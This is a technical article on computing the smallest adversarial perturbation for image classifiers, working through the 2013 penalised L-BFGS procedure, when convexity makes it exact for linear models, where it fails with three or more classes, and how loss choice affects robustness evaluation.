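# Finding the smallest adversarial perturbation: exact for convex classifiers, approximate for deep networks

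## The problem and the 2013 procedure

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. For an image classifier, it is usually a faint pattern added to the pixels, often too faint for a person to see. The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest such change, and its size is the distance from the original input to the nearest misclassified one.

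In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" for images altered in this way and proposed a procedure for finding the smallest alteration. They stated without proof that the procedure is exact when the classifier's loss is convex and only approximate for neural networks. Whether this claim holds depends on the classifier, the loss and the solver, not on convexity alone.

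### Classifiers, scores and losses

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a list of m numbers, and returns one of k labels. For a greyscale image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses from 0 to 1. Most classifiers compute a score for each label, s₁ to sₖ, and return the label with the highest score. In neural networks, these scores are called logits. The networks usually end in a softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the outputs are positive and sum to one like probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the label.

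The target region for a label l is the set of inputs to which the classifier assigns l. At the region's edge, the score for l equals the highest score among the other labels. Assigning l in these ties is convenient because the region then includes its edge and, if the scores are continuous, has a point closest to x.

A loss is a number that is low when the classifier favours a chosen label and high when it does not. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to l. In terms of the scores it equals

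log(exp s₁ + … + exp sₖ) − sₗ.

The cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, and it can keep falling as the input moves deeper into the target region. The truncated margin loss is the amount by which the highest score among the other labels exceeds the score of the target label l, or zero if l scores highest. It is therefore zero throughout the target region and positive everywhere else. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used this loss for their search in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

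An attack on a classifier uses the same loss as training, but it changes the input instead of the weights (the adjustable numbers inside the classifier).

### What counts as small

Write r for the perturbation, so that the altered input is x + r. "Smallest" means nothing until someone picks a norm, a rule that turns r into a single size. Three norms cover nearly everything that follows:

- the l1 norm, ‖r‖₁, adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels;
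- the l2 norm, ‖r‖₂, is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes;
- the l-infinity norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel.

The l1, l2 and l-infinity norms can rank the same two changes differently by size. In an image of 784 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in MNIST, changing one pixel by 0.5 gives a perturbation of size 0.5 in all three norms. Changing every pixel by 0.05 gives 39.2 in l1, 1.4 in l2 and 0.05 in l-infinity, so the second change is much larger in l1 but much smaller in l-infinity. Szegedy and colleagues used l2. Carlini and Wagner, who used l2 and l-infinity among others, say that no such norm perfectly matches human judgement of similarity.

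The altered input x + r must also be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. This is called the box constraint because the allowed inputs form an m-dimensional box. It can make the minimal perturbation larger, since a pixel already at 1 cannot get brighter and the rest of the change has to come from other pixels. Real image files also allow only 256 brightness levels per pixel. Carlini and Wagner solve the problem with continuous pixel values and round afterwards, which slightly degrades the result. In this literature, an "exact" answer normally means exact for the continuous problem.

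A targeted perturbation must produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted one may produce any wrong label. For an input that the classifier gets right, the untargeted minimum is therefore the smallest of the k − 1 targeted minima. Running a separate targeted search for each wrong label and keeping the closest result is slow, and Carlini and Wagner regard a direct untargeted search as quicker but often less accurate.

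### The problem and its substitute

Szegedy and colleagues stated the targeted problem for an image x and a label l as follows:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

D(x, l) denotes the resulting image x + r, the closest image to x that the classifier labels l. If several images are equally close, D(x, l) is any one of them. If the classifier already labels x as l, the solution is r = 0.

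The awkward part is the condition f(x + r) = l. It either holds or fails, and while it fails it gives a solver no slope to follow towards the target region. Szegedy and colleagues called exact computation a hard problem in general and put the loss in place of the condition:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

This is the penalised problem, and c, a positive number, is the penalty weight. When c is very large, any movement costs more than it saves in loss, and the solution stays at or near r = 0. When c is close to zero the size of r hardly matters, and with cross-entropy the solution can run far into the target region, well past the point where the label changed. The useful value lies in between, where the solution only just enters the region. The procedure looks for it like this:

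1. Choose a value of c.
2. Solve the penalised problem with box-constrained L-BFGS.
3. Check whether the classifier assigns l to x + r.
4. If it does, raise c to get a smaller perturbation. If it does not, lower c.
5. Repeat until the range of c is narrow, and keep the smallest perturbation that reached l.

L-BFGS is a descent method that chooses each step from the function's slope and a rough estimate of its curvature, which it builds from the last few steps. *L-BFGS-B*, by Zhu, Byrd and colleagues, provides code for the box-constrained version, which handles problems whose only constraints are a lower and an upper limit on each variable.

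Step 4 relies on a larger c giving a smaller perturbation, and a short argument shows that it never gives a larger one. Let r solve the problem at c, and let r′ solve it at a larger value c′. Since r is the best choice at c,

c|r| + loss(x + r, l) ≤ c|r′| + loss(x + r′, l).

Since r′ is the best choice at c′,

c′|r′| + loss(x + r′, l) ≤ c′|r| + loss(x + r, l).

Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves (c′ − c)(|r′| − |r|) ≤ 0. Since c′ is larger than c, |r′| cannot exceed |r|. This argument holds even if the loss is not convex, provided the solver finds the true best r at both values of c.

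The 2013 paper is slightly confusing here because it describes searching for the *minimum* c > 0 whose solution has label l. Since c multiplies the size of r, small values of c give large perturbations, when the goal is to find a small one. Carlini and Wagner, restating the method, describe a search for the c that yields the adversarial example at minimum distance, which must be the intended meaning. In their own attack, c multiplies the loss instead, so it is natural to look for the smallest c that succeeds.

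They also write the squared norm, ‖r‖₂², where the original has |r|. Squaring does not change which perturbation is smallest, and it removes the kink at r = 0, which is a problem for gradient-based solvers. However, it changes which value of c gives which solution.

### Convex in what?

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that their procedure would find D(x, l) exactly "in the case of convex losses". They added that neural networks are not convex in general, so the procedure approximates D(x, l) for these networks.

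A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside the set. A disc is convex and a ring is not. The pixel box is convex, and so is everything on one side of a flat plane. A function g is convex if

g(θu + (1 − θ)v) ≤ θg(u) + (1 − θ)g(v)

for all points u and v and every θ between 0 and 1. In a picture, the chord between any two points of the graph never dips below the graph. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, list among their examples every norm, the maximum of several numbers, and the "log-sum-exp" expression that appears in the cross-entropy formula above. The inputs at which a convex function stays at or below a fixed level always form a convex set. The reverse fails: the square root of |u| is at or below any positive level on an interval, which is convex, yet the function itself is not.

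A local minimum is an allowed point where the function is no higher than at nearby allowed points, and a global minimum is one where it is no higher than at any other allowed point. For a convex function on a convex set, every local minimum is a global minimum. If some allowed point v has a lower value than u, then every point on the segment from u to v is allowed, and by the inequality above, every point on it except u has a lower value than u. Some of these points are arbitrarily close to u, so u is not a local minimum.

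This argument fails without convexity. A descent method can settle in a local minimum, and Boyd and Vandenberghe warn that such methods give no information about how far the answer is from the best one. Other methods do find the global minimum, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

If the loss is convex, the penalised problem is too, because a positive multiple of a norm plus a convex function is convex and the box is a convex set. Any local minimum that a descent solver reaches is then a global minimum of that problem. Convexity alone does not guarantee that the right c makes this solution the minimal perturbation, and the proof for the two-class linear classifier shows what else is needed.

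The relevant convexity is in the input, with the weights held fixed. The loss of a linear softmax classifier is convex in this sense because each score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the log-sum-exp of such scores is convex in the pixels, and subtracting the linear score sₗ preserves convexity. The truncated margin loss of a linear classifier is also convex, since it is a maximum of linear functions.

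Many people in machine learning first meet convexity as a property of the training problem, where the loss is convex in the weights. This is easy to confuse with convexity in the input, which matters here because an attack changes the input. Take a two-class classifier with a single input x, a single weight w, and loss log(1 + exp(−wx²)). For any fixed x, the loss is convex in w, so training is easy. But it is not convex in x. With w = 1, the loss is about 0.69 at x = 0 and about 0.02 at both x = −2 and x = 2, so the chord between the outer points passes far below the graph.

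A deep network generally has neither kind of convexity. Even when one layer produces convex functions of the input, the next can multiply some of them by negative weights, which makes them concave, and add the results together.

### Why a distance that is too long misleads

Researchers use minimal perturbations mainly to measure robustness. Robust accuracy at a radius ε is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size up to ε. Suppose the nearest misclassified image is at distance 0.4 from an input, but a search returns one at 0.6. At ε = 0.5, the evaluator would wrongly count the input as robust.

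Errors of this kind can only make the smallest perturbation look larger than it is, because a search may miss the nearest misclassified image and return a valid one farther away. Testing more images therefore does not average the error away. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) states the untargeted problem in almost the 2013 form. It notes that the problem has no closed-form solution for the deep networks it studies and that every distance an attack returns is only an upper bound. High robust accuracy may therefore reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and the usual tests do not tell the two apart.

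Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, is a well-known case of this confusion. It appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks. The defence had mostly kept the older searches from finding the networks' mistakes, without removing them.

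An attack's software implementation can produce the same illusion, even without a defence. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 102 attacks, scoring each by how close it came to the best results of the whole pool. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the APGD attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Even a perfect score would not prove that an attack had found the smallest perturbation, because the pool's best results are only upper bounds on it.

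How precisely we can determine the smallest adversarial perturbation depends on the classifier. For a two-class linear classifier, a short formula gives it. For small image networks, exact solvers can sometimes find it and prove that it is the smallest, given enough time. For full-size image networks, we can only bound its size. An attack gives an upper bound, and a certificate (a proof that no misclassified input lies within some radius) gives a lower bound.

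## A two-class linear classifier, where the procedure is exact

A two-class linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks a class by the sign of the total. This total, called the score, is s(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of the products and b is the constant. If the target class is the one with s ≥ 0, the target region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, including the boundary itself. For an input x with a negative score, the minimal perturbation is the shortest step from x to that boundary.

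### The closed form

A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, so it reaches the target region when w·r is at least |w·x + b|. The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖*, is the largest value of w·r over all perturbations r of size at most 1. A perturbation of size ‖r‖ can therefore raise the score by at most ‖w‖*‖r‖, which means that any successful r satisfies

‖r‖ ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖*.

Some r of size 1 achieves the largest value, and stretching or shrinking it until it just reaches the boundary turns the inequality into an equality. The right-hand side is therefore the exact distance. The best direction depends on the norm:

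- The l2 norm is its own dual, and the best r points along w.
- The dual of l-infinity is l1. The best r changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight.
- The dual of l1 is l-infinity. The best r puts the whole change into the pixel whose weight is largest in absolute value.

With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (0, 0), the score starts at −5. The l2 norm of w is 5, so the l2 distance is 5/5 = 1, with r = (0.6, 0.8). The l-infinity distance is 5/7, or about 0.71, with both pixels rising by 5/7. The l1 distance is 5/4, with r = (0, 1.25). In all three cases the new score is zero, which counts as the target class.

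Boyd and Vandenberghe derive a dual problem for finding the smallest vector that satisfies a set of linear equations. With the single equation w·r = 5, the dual is to maximise 5ν subject to |ν|‖w‖* ≤ 1, and the answer is again 5/‖w‖*. DeepFool, an attack on deep networks, also uses this formula. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps towards the solution of the linear problem, and repeats until the label changes.

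With many pixels, the distances can be very small. If a classifier has 784 weights, each 0.1 in absolute value, and the score is again −5, then the l1 norm of w is 78.4, and changing each pixel by 0.064 is enough to flip the label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) uses the same formula for classifiers without a constant term, where a perturbation of size ε can flip the label exactly when ε‖w‖* is at least |w·x|.

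They also point out that such a perturbation may change the input's true class. They call a perturbation consistent if it leaves the true rule's score unchanged. If the true class in the example depended only on the second pixel, a consistent perturbation could change only the first, and the l2 distance would rise from 1 to 5/3. The 2013 problem doesn't have this restriction, so its answer here is 1.

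### Running the penalised problem

For two classes, the cross-entropy loss reduces to the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−s)). This loss depends only on the score, so for any given l2 length t the best perturbation points along w. Leaving out the box for now, we can write r = t(0.6, 0.8), which gives a score of 5t − 5, and the penalised problem has a single unknown:

minimise ct + log(1 + exp(5 − 5t)) over t ≥ 0.

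The slope of this expression is zero when 5/(1 + exp(5t − 5)) = c, which rearranges to

t = 1 + (1/5) log((5 − c)/c).

When c is above about 4.97, the expression increases as t increases from 0, so the solution is t = 0. Below that value, the solution gives the target class a probability of 1 − c/5.

| Penalty weight c | Length of r | Probability of target class | Target reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
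| 5 | 0 | 0.007 | no |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.2 | no |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | yes, just |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.8 | yes |
| 0.1 | 1.78 | 0.98 | yes |

The procedure finds the minimal perturbation at c = 2.5, the largest c that succeeds. The value of c does not need to be exact, because near 2.5 an error of 0.01 changes the perturbation's length by only about 0.0016.

Every c from 2.5 down towards zero succeeds here, so the "minimum c" that Szegedy and colleagues describe does not exist. As c shrinks, the perturbation keeps growing, reaching a length of 2.70 at c = 0.001. If c multiplies the loss instead, minimising t + c·log(1 + exp(5 − 5t)) leaves the input unchanged when c is below 0.20 and gives the minimal perturbation at c = 0.4, the smallest value that succeeds.

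Choosing the smallest c that succeeds is therefore exact in the linear example. Carlini and Wagner tested this rule on a deep network for MNIST digits, comparing it with the best result from all the values of c they tried. The rule came within 5% of that result 70% of the time and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

### Why the procedure is exact

The table shows that the procedure works for one set of numbers. The general proof has three steps, and only the last two use convexity.

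**Step 1: each solution is the closest point at its own loss level.** Let r̂ be a global solution of the penalised problem for some c > 0, and let r be any other allowed perturbation whose loss is no higher. Since r̂ is a solution,

c‖r̂‖ + loss(x + r̂, l) ≤ c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) ≤ c‖r‖ + loss(x + r̂, l).

Cancelling the loss of r̂ from the two ends leaves ‖r̂‖ ≤ ‖r‖. At c = 4, for example, the solution does not reach the target, but it is still the smallest perturbation that brings the loss down to 1.61. The argument does not require the loss to be convex or even continuous.

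This is a special case of a theorem from operations research, which Everett (1963) proved in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* for arbitrary functions on arbitrary sets, with any finite number of constraints. He called the method "fail-safe" because any solution it finds is a true solution, though it may not find one. A later letter to the same journal, *A Note on the “Fail-Safe” Properties of the “Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method”*, disputed the label. In simple problems with a non-convex objective, each penalised problem was easy to solve, but the letter found no way to combine the answers into even a reasonable approximation for the original problem. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that each answer is correct for its own constraint level but not that any answer will have the level we want.

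**Step 2: with a convex loss, the procedure reaches every loss level.** Let L be a loss level below the loss at x, and let r* be the smallest allowed perturbation that brings the loss down to L. Assume also that some allowed input has a loss strictly below L. Such an input is called strictly feasible, and the assumption that one exists is called Slater's condition.

On a graph with loss on the horizontal axis and perturbation size on the vertical axis, the shaded region contains every point (u, t) for which some allowed perturbation has loss at most u and size at most t. If the loss is convex, the region is convex too, because averaging two perturbations gives a loss and a size no greater than the averages of theirs. The point (L, ‖r*‖) lies on the region's lower edge, with no shaded points directly below it.

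Boyd and Vandenberghe use the fact that a straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not meet. Here, a line through (L, ‖r*‖) has the whole shaded set on or above it. The line cannot be vertical, because the strictly feasible input gives a shaded point to the left of L. It cannot be horizontal either, because r = 0 is allowed and is smaller than r*. It must therefore slope downwards, with some slope −λ, so every allowed r satisfies

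‖r‖ + λ·loss(x + r, l) ≥ ‖r*‖ + λL ≥ ‖r*‖ + λ·loss(x + r*, l).

Dividing by λ shows that r* solves the penalised problem with c = 1/λ. This result is known as strong duality, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. Where the lower edge is smooth, λ is also the extra distance per unit of loss that a small further reduction in loss requires. In the example, λ is 0.4 at the boundary, so c = 1/0.4 = 2.5, the value in the table.

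Without convexity, the lower edge can have a dent that no such line touches, so the penalised problem skips the loss levels inside the dent. Brooks and Geoffrion (*Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, 1966) observe that many problems of practical interest have no suitable multipliers. The basic existence conditions they cite are the ones used here: a convex set of choices, convex functions and a mild extra requirement such as Slater's.

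The extra requirement matters even for a linear classifier. Suppose the loss is the square of the truncated margin loss, which is max(0, 5 − 5t)² in the example. It is convex and is zero exactly on the target region, but it is never negative, so there is no strictly feasible point at level zero. The penalised solution has length 1 − c/50 for c up to 50, so it falls short of the target for every positive c, although it gets as close as we like when c is small. The unsquared loss has no strictly feasible point at level zero either, but its slope stays nonzero as it reaches the boundary, and every positive c below 5 gives a length of exactly 1. Slater's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

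**Step 3: A descent method can find each solution, up to its stopping tolerance.** The penalised problem is convex, so every local minimum is global.

To get from these steps to the minimal adversarial perturbation, the loss has to identify the target region correctly. Here it does: the logistic loss falls as the score rises, so s ≥ 0 holds exactly when the loss is at most log 2, or about 0.69. Taking L = log 2 makes r* the minimal perturbation. The whole argument therefore rests on three conditions:

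- The region condition: the target region is exactly the set of inputs where the loss is at or below some fixed level.
- The no-gap condition: the minimal perturbation solves the penalised problem for some c.
- The global-solution condition: the solver finds the global minimum of each penalised problem.

With three classes, the region condition fails for some linear classifiers, even though the loss is still convex. The other two conditions can fail for a ReLU network (one whose units output max(0, input)) with a single input. Carlini and Wagner assert that the no-gap condition holds for their own version of the problem, but they don't prove it or assume convexity.

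The region condition also justifies the search over c. As c falls, the solution cannot get smaller and its loss cannot rise, because a larger perturbation with a higher loss would not be a solution. If the loss is low enough for the target label at one value of c, it is also low enough at every smaller value. A single threshold therefore separates the values of c that succeed from those that fail, and repeatedly halving the interval will find it.

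In the convex case, the search can even measure its own error. For any c, the minimum over allowed r of

‖r‖ + (loss(x + r, l) − L)/c

is a lower bound on the minimal distance, because the minimal perturbation itself makes the second term zero or negative. The perturbation that solves the penalised problem also minimises this expression. At c = 3, the example's solution misses the target, but the expression equals 0.993, so no successful perturbation can be shorter than that. At c = 2, the search finds a successful perturbation of length 1.081. These two runs place the true distance between 0.993 and 1.081 without using the closed form. The lower bound is valid only if the solver has found the global minimum.

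### Ties

The three conditions guarantee that the minimal perturbation is among the solutions for some c. If that c has several solutions, the solver may return a different one.

Some ties are harmless. If both weights were 4, a perturbation could split the same total l1 change between the two pixels in any proportion. These perturbations would all be the same size, so any of them would work.

Ties between solutions of different sizes cause errors. An example uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), which is standard for support vector machines, in place of the logistic loss. The hinge loss is convex, and the target region is exactly where it is at most 1. The penalised problem is to minimise ct + max(0, 6 − 5t). The solution is t = 1.2 for every c below 5 and t = 0 for every c above 5. At c = 5, every length from 0 to 1.2 is a solution, including the correct length of 1. A search that tries values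 on either side of 5 will report 1.2, which is 20% too long, even though all three conditions hold.

Boyd and Vandenberghe note that other points may tie with the minimal point at the right multiplier, and that a strictly convex objective, one whose graph has no straight stretches, rules out ties. Squaring the l2 norm makes the objective strictly convex. With ct² in place of ct, the hinge example has the single solution t = 2.5/c for c above about 2.08, so t = 1 at c = 2.5.

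We can also keep the original norm and add a step. When the problem is convex, every point on the segment between two tied solutions is also a solution. If one solution changes the label and the other doesn't, the loss is exactly L at some point on the segment between them, and by step 1 this point is the minimal perturbation. In the hinge example, the segment runs from (0, 0) to (0.72, 0.96), and the label changes at (0.6, 0.8).

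### The box

The closed form ignores the limits on pixel values. In the example, the minimal l2 and l-infinity perturbations keep both pixels between 0 and 1, but the minimal l1 perturbation, (0, 1.25), pushes the second pixel past 1. The smallest l1 perturbation within the limits raises the second pixel to 1, which adds 4 to the score, and gets the remaining 1 from the first pixel. This gives r = (1/3, 1), whose l1 size is 4/3 instead of 5/4. When the closed-form perturbation violates the limits, its size is only a lower bound on the size of the smallest allowed perturbation.

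The procedure stays exact because the box is convex and the proof is already restricted to allowed perturbations. The box changes only the threshold. For the l1 norm with logistic loss, it lowers the largest successful c from 2 to 1.5.

The box can also exclude most or all of the target region. If b were −7 instead of −5, the only valid image in the target class would be (1, 1), with a score of zero. Slater's condition would fail at L = log 2, but with the l2 norm any c up to about 2.12 would give the right answer. Boyd and Vandenberghe give a weaker form of the condition in which linear constraints need not hold strictly. This weaker form covers the constraint s ≥ 0, and the result also holds for the logistic loss because that loss has a non-zero slope at the boundary. If b were −8, no valid image would belong to the target class, and the search would fail for every c.

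## A linear classifier with three classes, where a convex loss is not enough

The penalised search is not always exact for convex losses when a classifier has more than two classes. The cross-entropy loss of a linear softmax classifier is convex in the input for any number of classes, so a descent method can solve every penalised problem. But with three classes, the search can still return a perturbation that is longer than necessary, because the loss no longer determines whether the classifier predicts the target class.

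### A worked example

Take an image with two pixels, u and v, and a classifier with the scores

s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1 − u, s₃ = −v.

At the original image, (0, 0), the scores are 0, 1 and 0, so the label is class 2. The target is class 1, and ties count as the target. The classifier outputs class 1 when u is at least 1 and v is at least 0, so the closest target point is (1, 0), at an l2 distance of 1.

With cross-entropy, the penalised problem is

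minimise c√(u² + v²) + log(1 + exp(1 − u) + exp(−v)).

Raising u lowers the score of class 2, which is necessary. Raising v lowers the score of class 3, which is not, because class 3 only ties with class 1 at the start. But it does reduce the loss, so the solver spends part of the perturbation on it. Setting the slope in each pixel to zero and eliminating c gives

exp(1 − u)/u = exp(−v)/v.

As c falls, the solution moves along this curve and enters the target region at u = 1, where v = exp(−v), so v is about 0.567. The search returns this point, (1, 0.567), at c of about 0.45. Its length is 1.15, which is 15% longer than the smallest adversarial perturbation.

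| Penalty weight c | Solution (u, v) | Length | Loss | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.55 | class 2 |
| 0.532 | (0.50, 0.24) | 0.55 | 1.23 | class 2 |
| 0.494 | (0.73, 0.38) | 0.82 | 1.10 | class 2 |
| 0.4478 | (1, 0.57) | 1.15 | 0.94 | class 1, just |
| 0.3 | (1, 0.79) | 1.27 | 0.90 | class 1 |

A finer search over c would not help. The loss at the correct answer, (1, 0), is log 3, or about 1.10. The solution at c = 0.494 has the same loss and a length of 0.82, so it scores better than (1, 0) at every positive c. The no-gap condition therefore fails too, but only because the region condition does. The search still finds the smallest perturbation for each loss level, as the two-class proof guarantees, but none of these is the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

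The size of the error depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on the labels. Multiplying all three scores by 10 leaves every label and the minimal perturbation unchanged, but the search overshoots by only 1.5%. Dividing them by 10 raises the overshoot to 35%. When the scores are close together, softmax gives the losing classes more of the probability, so the solver gains more by lowering their scores.

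With more classes, the perturbation found by the cross-entropy search can be even longer relative to the minimal one. Suppose there are ten classes, and each of classes 3 to 10 has its own pixel and a score equal to minus that pixel's brightness. The minimal perturbation still changes only the first pixel and has length 1. The cross-entropy search also raises each of the other eight pixels to 0.567, for a total length of 1.89.

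### Why no loss level marks the target region

In the two-pixel example, (1, 0) belongs to class 1 and has a loss of 1.10, while (0.9, 1) belongs to class 2 and has a loss of 0.91. Any level that includes the first point also includes the second, so the region condition fails.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, work out how far the range of losses for a predicted label can overlap with the range for a label that is not predicted. With K classes, the cross-entropy loss can be as high as log K for the predicted label and as low as log 2 for any other. For K = 2, the ranges meet at log 2, so that value separates them. For K = 10, a label can be predicted with barely more than 10% probability, if the other nine share the rest equally, or not predicted with almost 50%, if one other label has slightly more.

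A cross-entropy search can still bound the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation from both sides. Every target input has a loss of at most log K, so the smallest perturbation that brings the loss down to log K cannot be larger than the minimal adversarial perturbation. In the two-pixel example, this gives a lower bound of 0.82, and the successful perturbation gives an upper bound of 1.15. The true distance is 1.

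### The truncated margin loss repairs the search

The truncated margin loss is zero exactly on the target region, so it meets the region condition with any number of classes, and for a linear classifier it is convex too. In the example, the penalised problem becomes

minimise c√(u² + v²) + max(0, 1 − u, −v).

Raising v from zero now increases the distance without reducing the loss. Along v = 0, each unit of u adds c to the objective through the distance term and lowers the loss by 1 until u reaches 1, after which the loss stops falling. The minimum is therefore at exactly (1, 0) for every positive c below 1, and every c above 1 leaves the image unchanged.

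A similar threshold exists for any linear classifier whose target region contains a valid image. The region has flat faces, so there is a positive number γ such that every valid image at distance d from the region has a loss of at least γd. If c is below γ and a proposed solution lies outside the region, moving it to the nearest valid target image adds at most cd to the distance term and removes at least γd from the loss, so it was not optimal. Every solution therefore lies inside the region, where the loss is zero and only the distance matters. This proves, for linear classifiers and this loss, the equivalence that Carlini and Wagner assert for their version of the problem.

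L-BFGS relies on smoothly changing slopes, but the truncated margin loss has kinks where the highest-scoring rival changes and where the loss reaches zero. The loss log(1 + exp(m)), where m is the highest rival score minus the target score, is smoother, although it still has a kink where two rivals tie for the highest score. It is also convex for a linear classifier, and it equals log 2 exactly where the target ties with the highest-scoring rival. In the example, it gives the right answer at c = 0.5.

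Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for their attack, each of which was supposed to be at or below zero exactly when the target class wins. One was cross-entropy, shifted by a constant to fit this rule, but no constant works in general with three or more classes. Another reaches zero only when the target's probability is at least 0.5, which is too strict. In the two-pixel example, some valid images are in class 1, but none gives that class a probability above 42%.

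On a deep network for MNIST digits, with target classes chosen at random, Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had an average l2 length of 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the truncated margin loss. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the region condition, because they attribute cross-entropy's poor result to its slope, which was tiny near the original image and much steeper near the adversarial one, so that no single c suited the whole descent.

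### Solving the linear problem directly

A linear classifier does not need a penalised search at all. Class l wins when its score is at least as high as each of the other K − 1 scores, and each of these comparisons is a linear inequality in the pixels. The targeted problem is therefore

minimise ‖r‖₂² subject to sₗ(x + r) ≥ sⱼ(x + r) for every j ≠ l, and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

This is a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Because the objective is convex, standard solvers find the global minimum up to a numerical tolerance. For an MNIST digit, the problem has 784 unknowns, nine score comparisons and limits on each pixel. With the l1 or l-infinity norm, the problem can be written as a linear program.

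The untargeted problem needs different treatment. The original class y wins on a convex region with flat faces, and the perturbation has to leave that region. With three or more classes, the inputs outside it generally do not form a convex set, so no convex loss can have them as a level set. But leaving only requires one rival to catch up with y, and for each rival k the points where this has happened lie on one side of a hyperplane. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, solve the l2 problem by taking the closest of these K − 1 hyperplanes. With wₖ for the weights of class k and the dual norm from the two-class formula, the distance in any of the three norms is

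the smallest, over k ≠ y, of (s_y(x) − sₖ(x)) / ‖w_y − wₖ‖*.

The same shortcut does not work for a chosen target. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) point out in *Learning with a Strong Adversary* that the target class must beat the original class, but that this is not sufficient. Suppose the two-pixel example started at (0, −0.5), ignoring the box. The shortest step that makes the scores of classes 1 and 2 equal ends at (1, −0.5), where class 3 has the highest score, 0.5. The closest point that belongs to class 1 is still (1, 0), which is 1.12 from the start, compared with 1 for the shorter step.

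Like the two-class formula, this one does not account for the box, so *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives it only for unrestricted inputs. In the example, the hyperplane nearest to (0, 0) is the one for class 3, at a distance of 0.71, but the step to it ends at (0.5, −0.5), which is not a valid image. Within the box, the smallest untargeted perturbation has length 1.

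The box constraint is easy to include when there is only one rival class. With the l2 norm, the smallest r is a multiple t of wₖ − w_y, clipped so that each perturbed pixel stays between 0 and 1. Increasing t until classes k and y have equal scores gives the distance for rival k, so an MNIST digit requires only nine one-dimensional searches.

Many untargeted attacks instead fix a radius and look for the perturbation within it that maximises the loss for the correct class. For a linear model, this means maximising a convex function, which can have several local maxima. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) tested this approach on a million random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. When a misclassified input existed within the radius, an ordinary gradient search with two random starts found one 96.16% of the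 time. When only one of the two wrong classes was within reach, the success rate was 92.39%. Maximising each wrong class's lead over the correct class separately succeeded every time, because every local maximum of a linear function on a convex set is also a global maximum.

Even a perfect maximiser of cross-entropy loss can miss an adversarial example. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with inputs p and q and scores −q, −p and p for classes 1, 2 and 3. At (0, −1), class 1 has a score of 1 and the others have 0. Within an l2 radius of 0.8, the cross-entropy loss is highest at (0, −0.2), where both other scores are closer to class 1's but still below it. But (0.57, −0.43) is also within the radius, and class 3 has the highest score there. The nearest point where another class ties with class 1 is (0.5, −0.5),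 at a distance of 0.71. If an evaluator kept enlarging the radius until the cross-entropy maximiser reached a tie, the search would stop at a distance of 1, which is 41% too large.

### The linear classifiers in the 2013 experiments

Szegedy and colleagues trained three linear softmax classifiers on MNIST, each with a different strength λ of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also tested two networks with sigmoid units, as well as a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input.

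Their measure of distortion is the root mean square change per pixel, which is the square root of the average squared change over the 784 pixels. Multiplying it by 28, the square root of 784, gives the l2 length of the perturbation. The table shows the average distortion needed to bring accuracy on the training set down to 0%.

| Model | Test error | Average distortion | Average l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
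| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |
| Sigmoid, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Sigmoid, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with softmax | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |

The direction of these changes matters much more than their size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 produced only 5.0% errors on the first linear classifier, although it was larger than the average adversarial distortion of 0.062. This is because, in a linear classifier, a perturbation along the difference between two classes' weights changes their relative score 28 times as much as random noise with the same root mean square typically does.

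The paper does not report checking the rows for the linear classifiers against the exact answer, which a quadratic program could have computed. If the search used cross-entropy, the usual loss for softmax classifiers, convexity did not guarantee exact results for these ten-class models. The average lengths are still upper bounds on the true minimum average, but the size of the gap depends on the trained weights.

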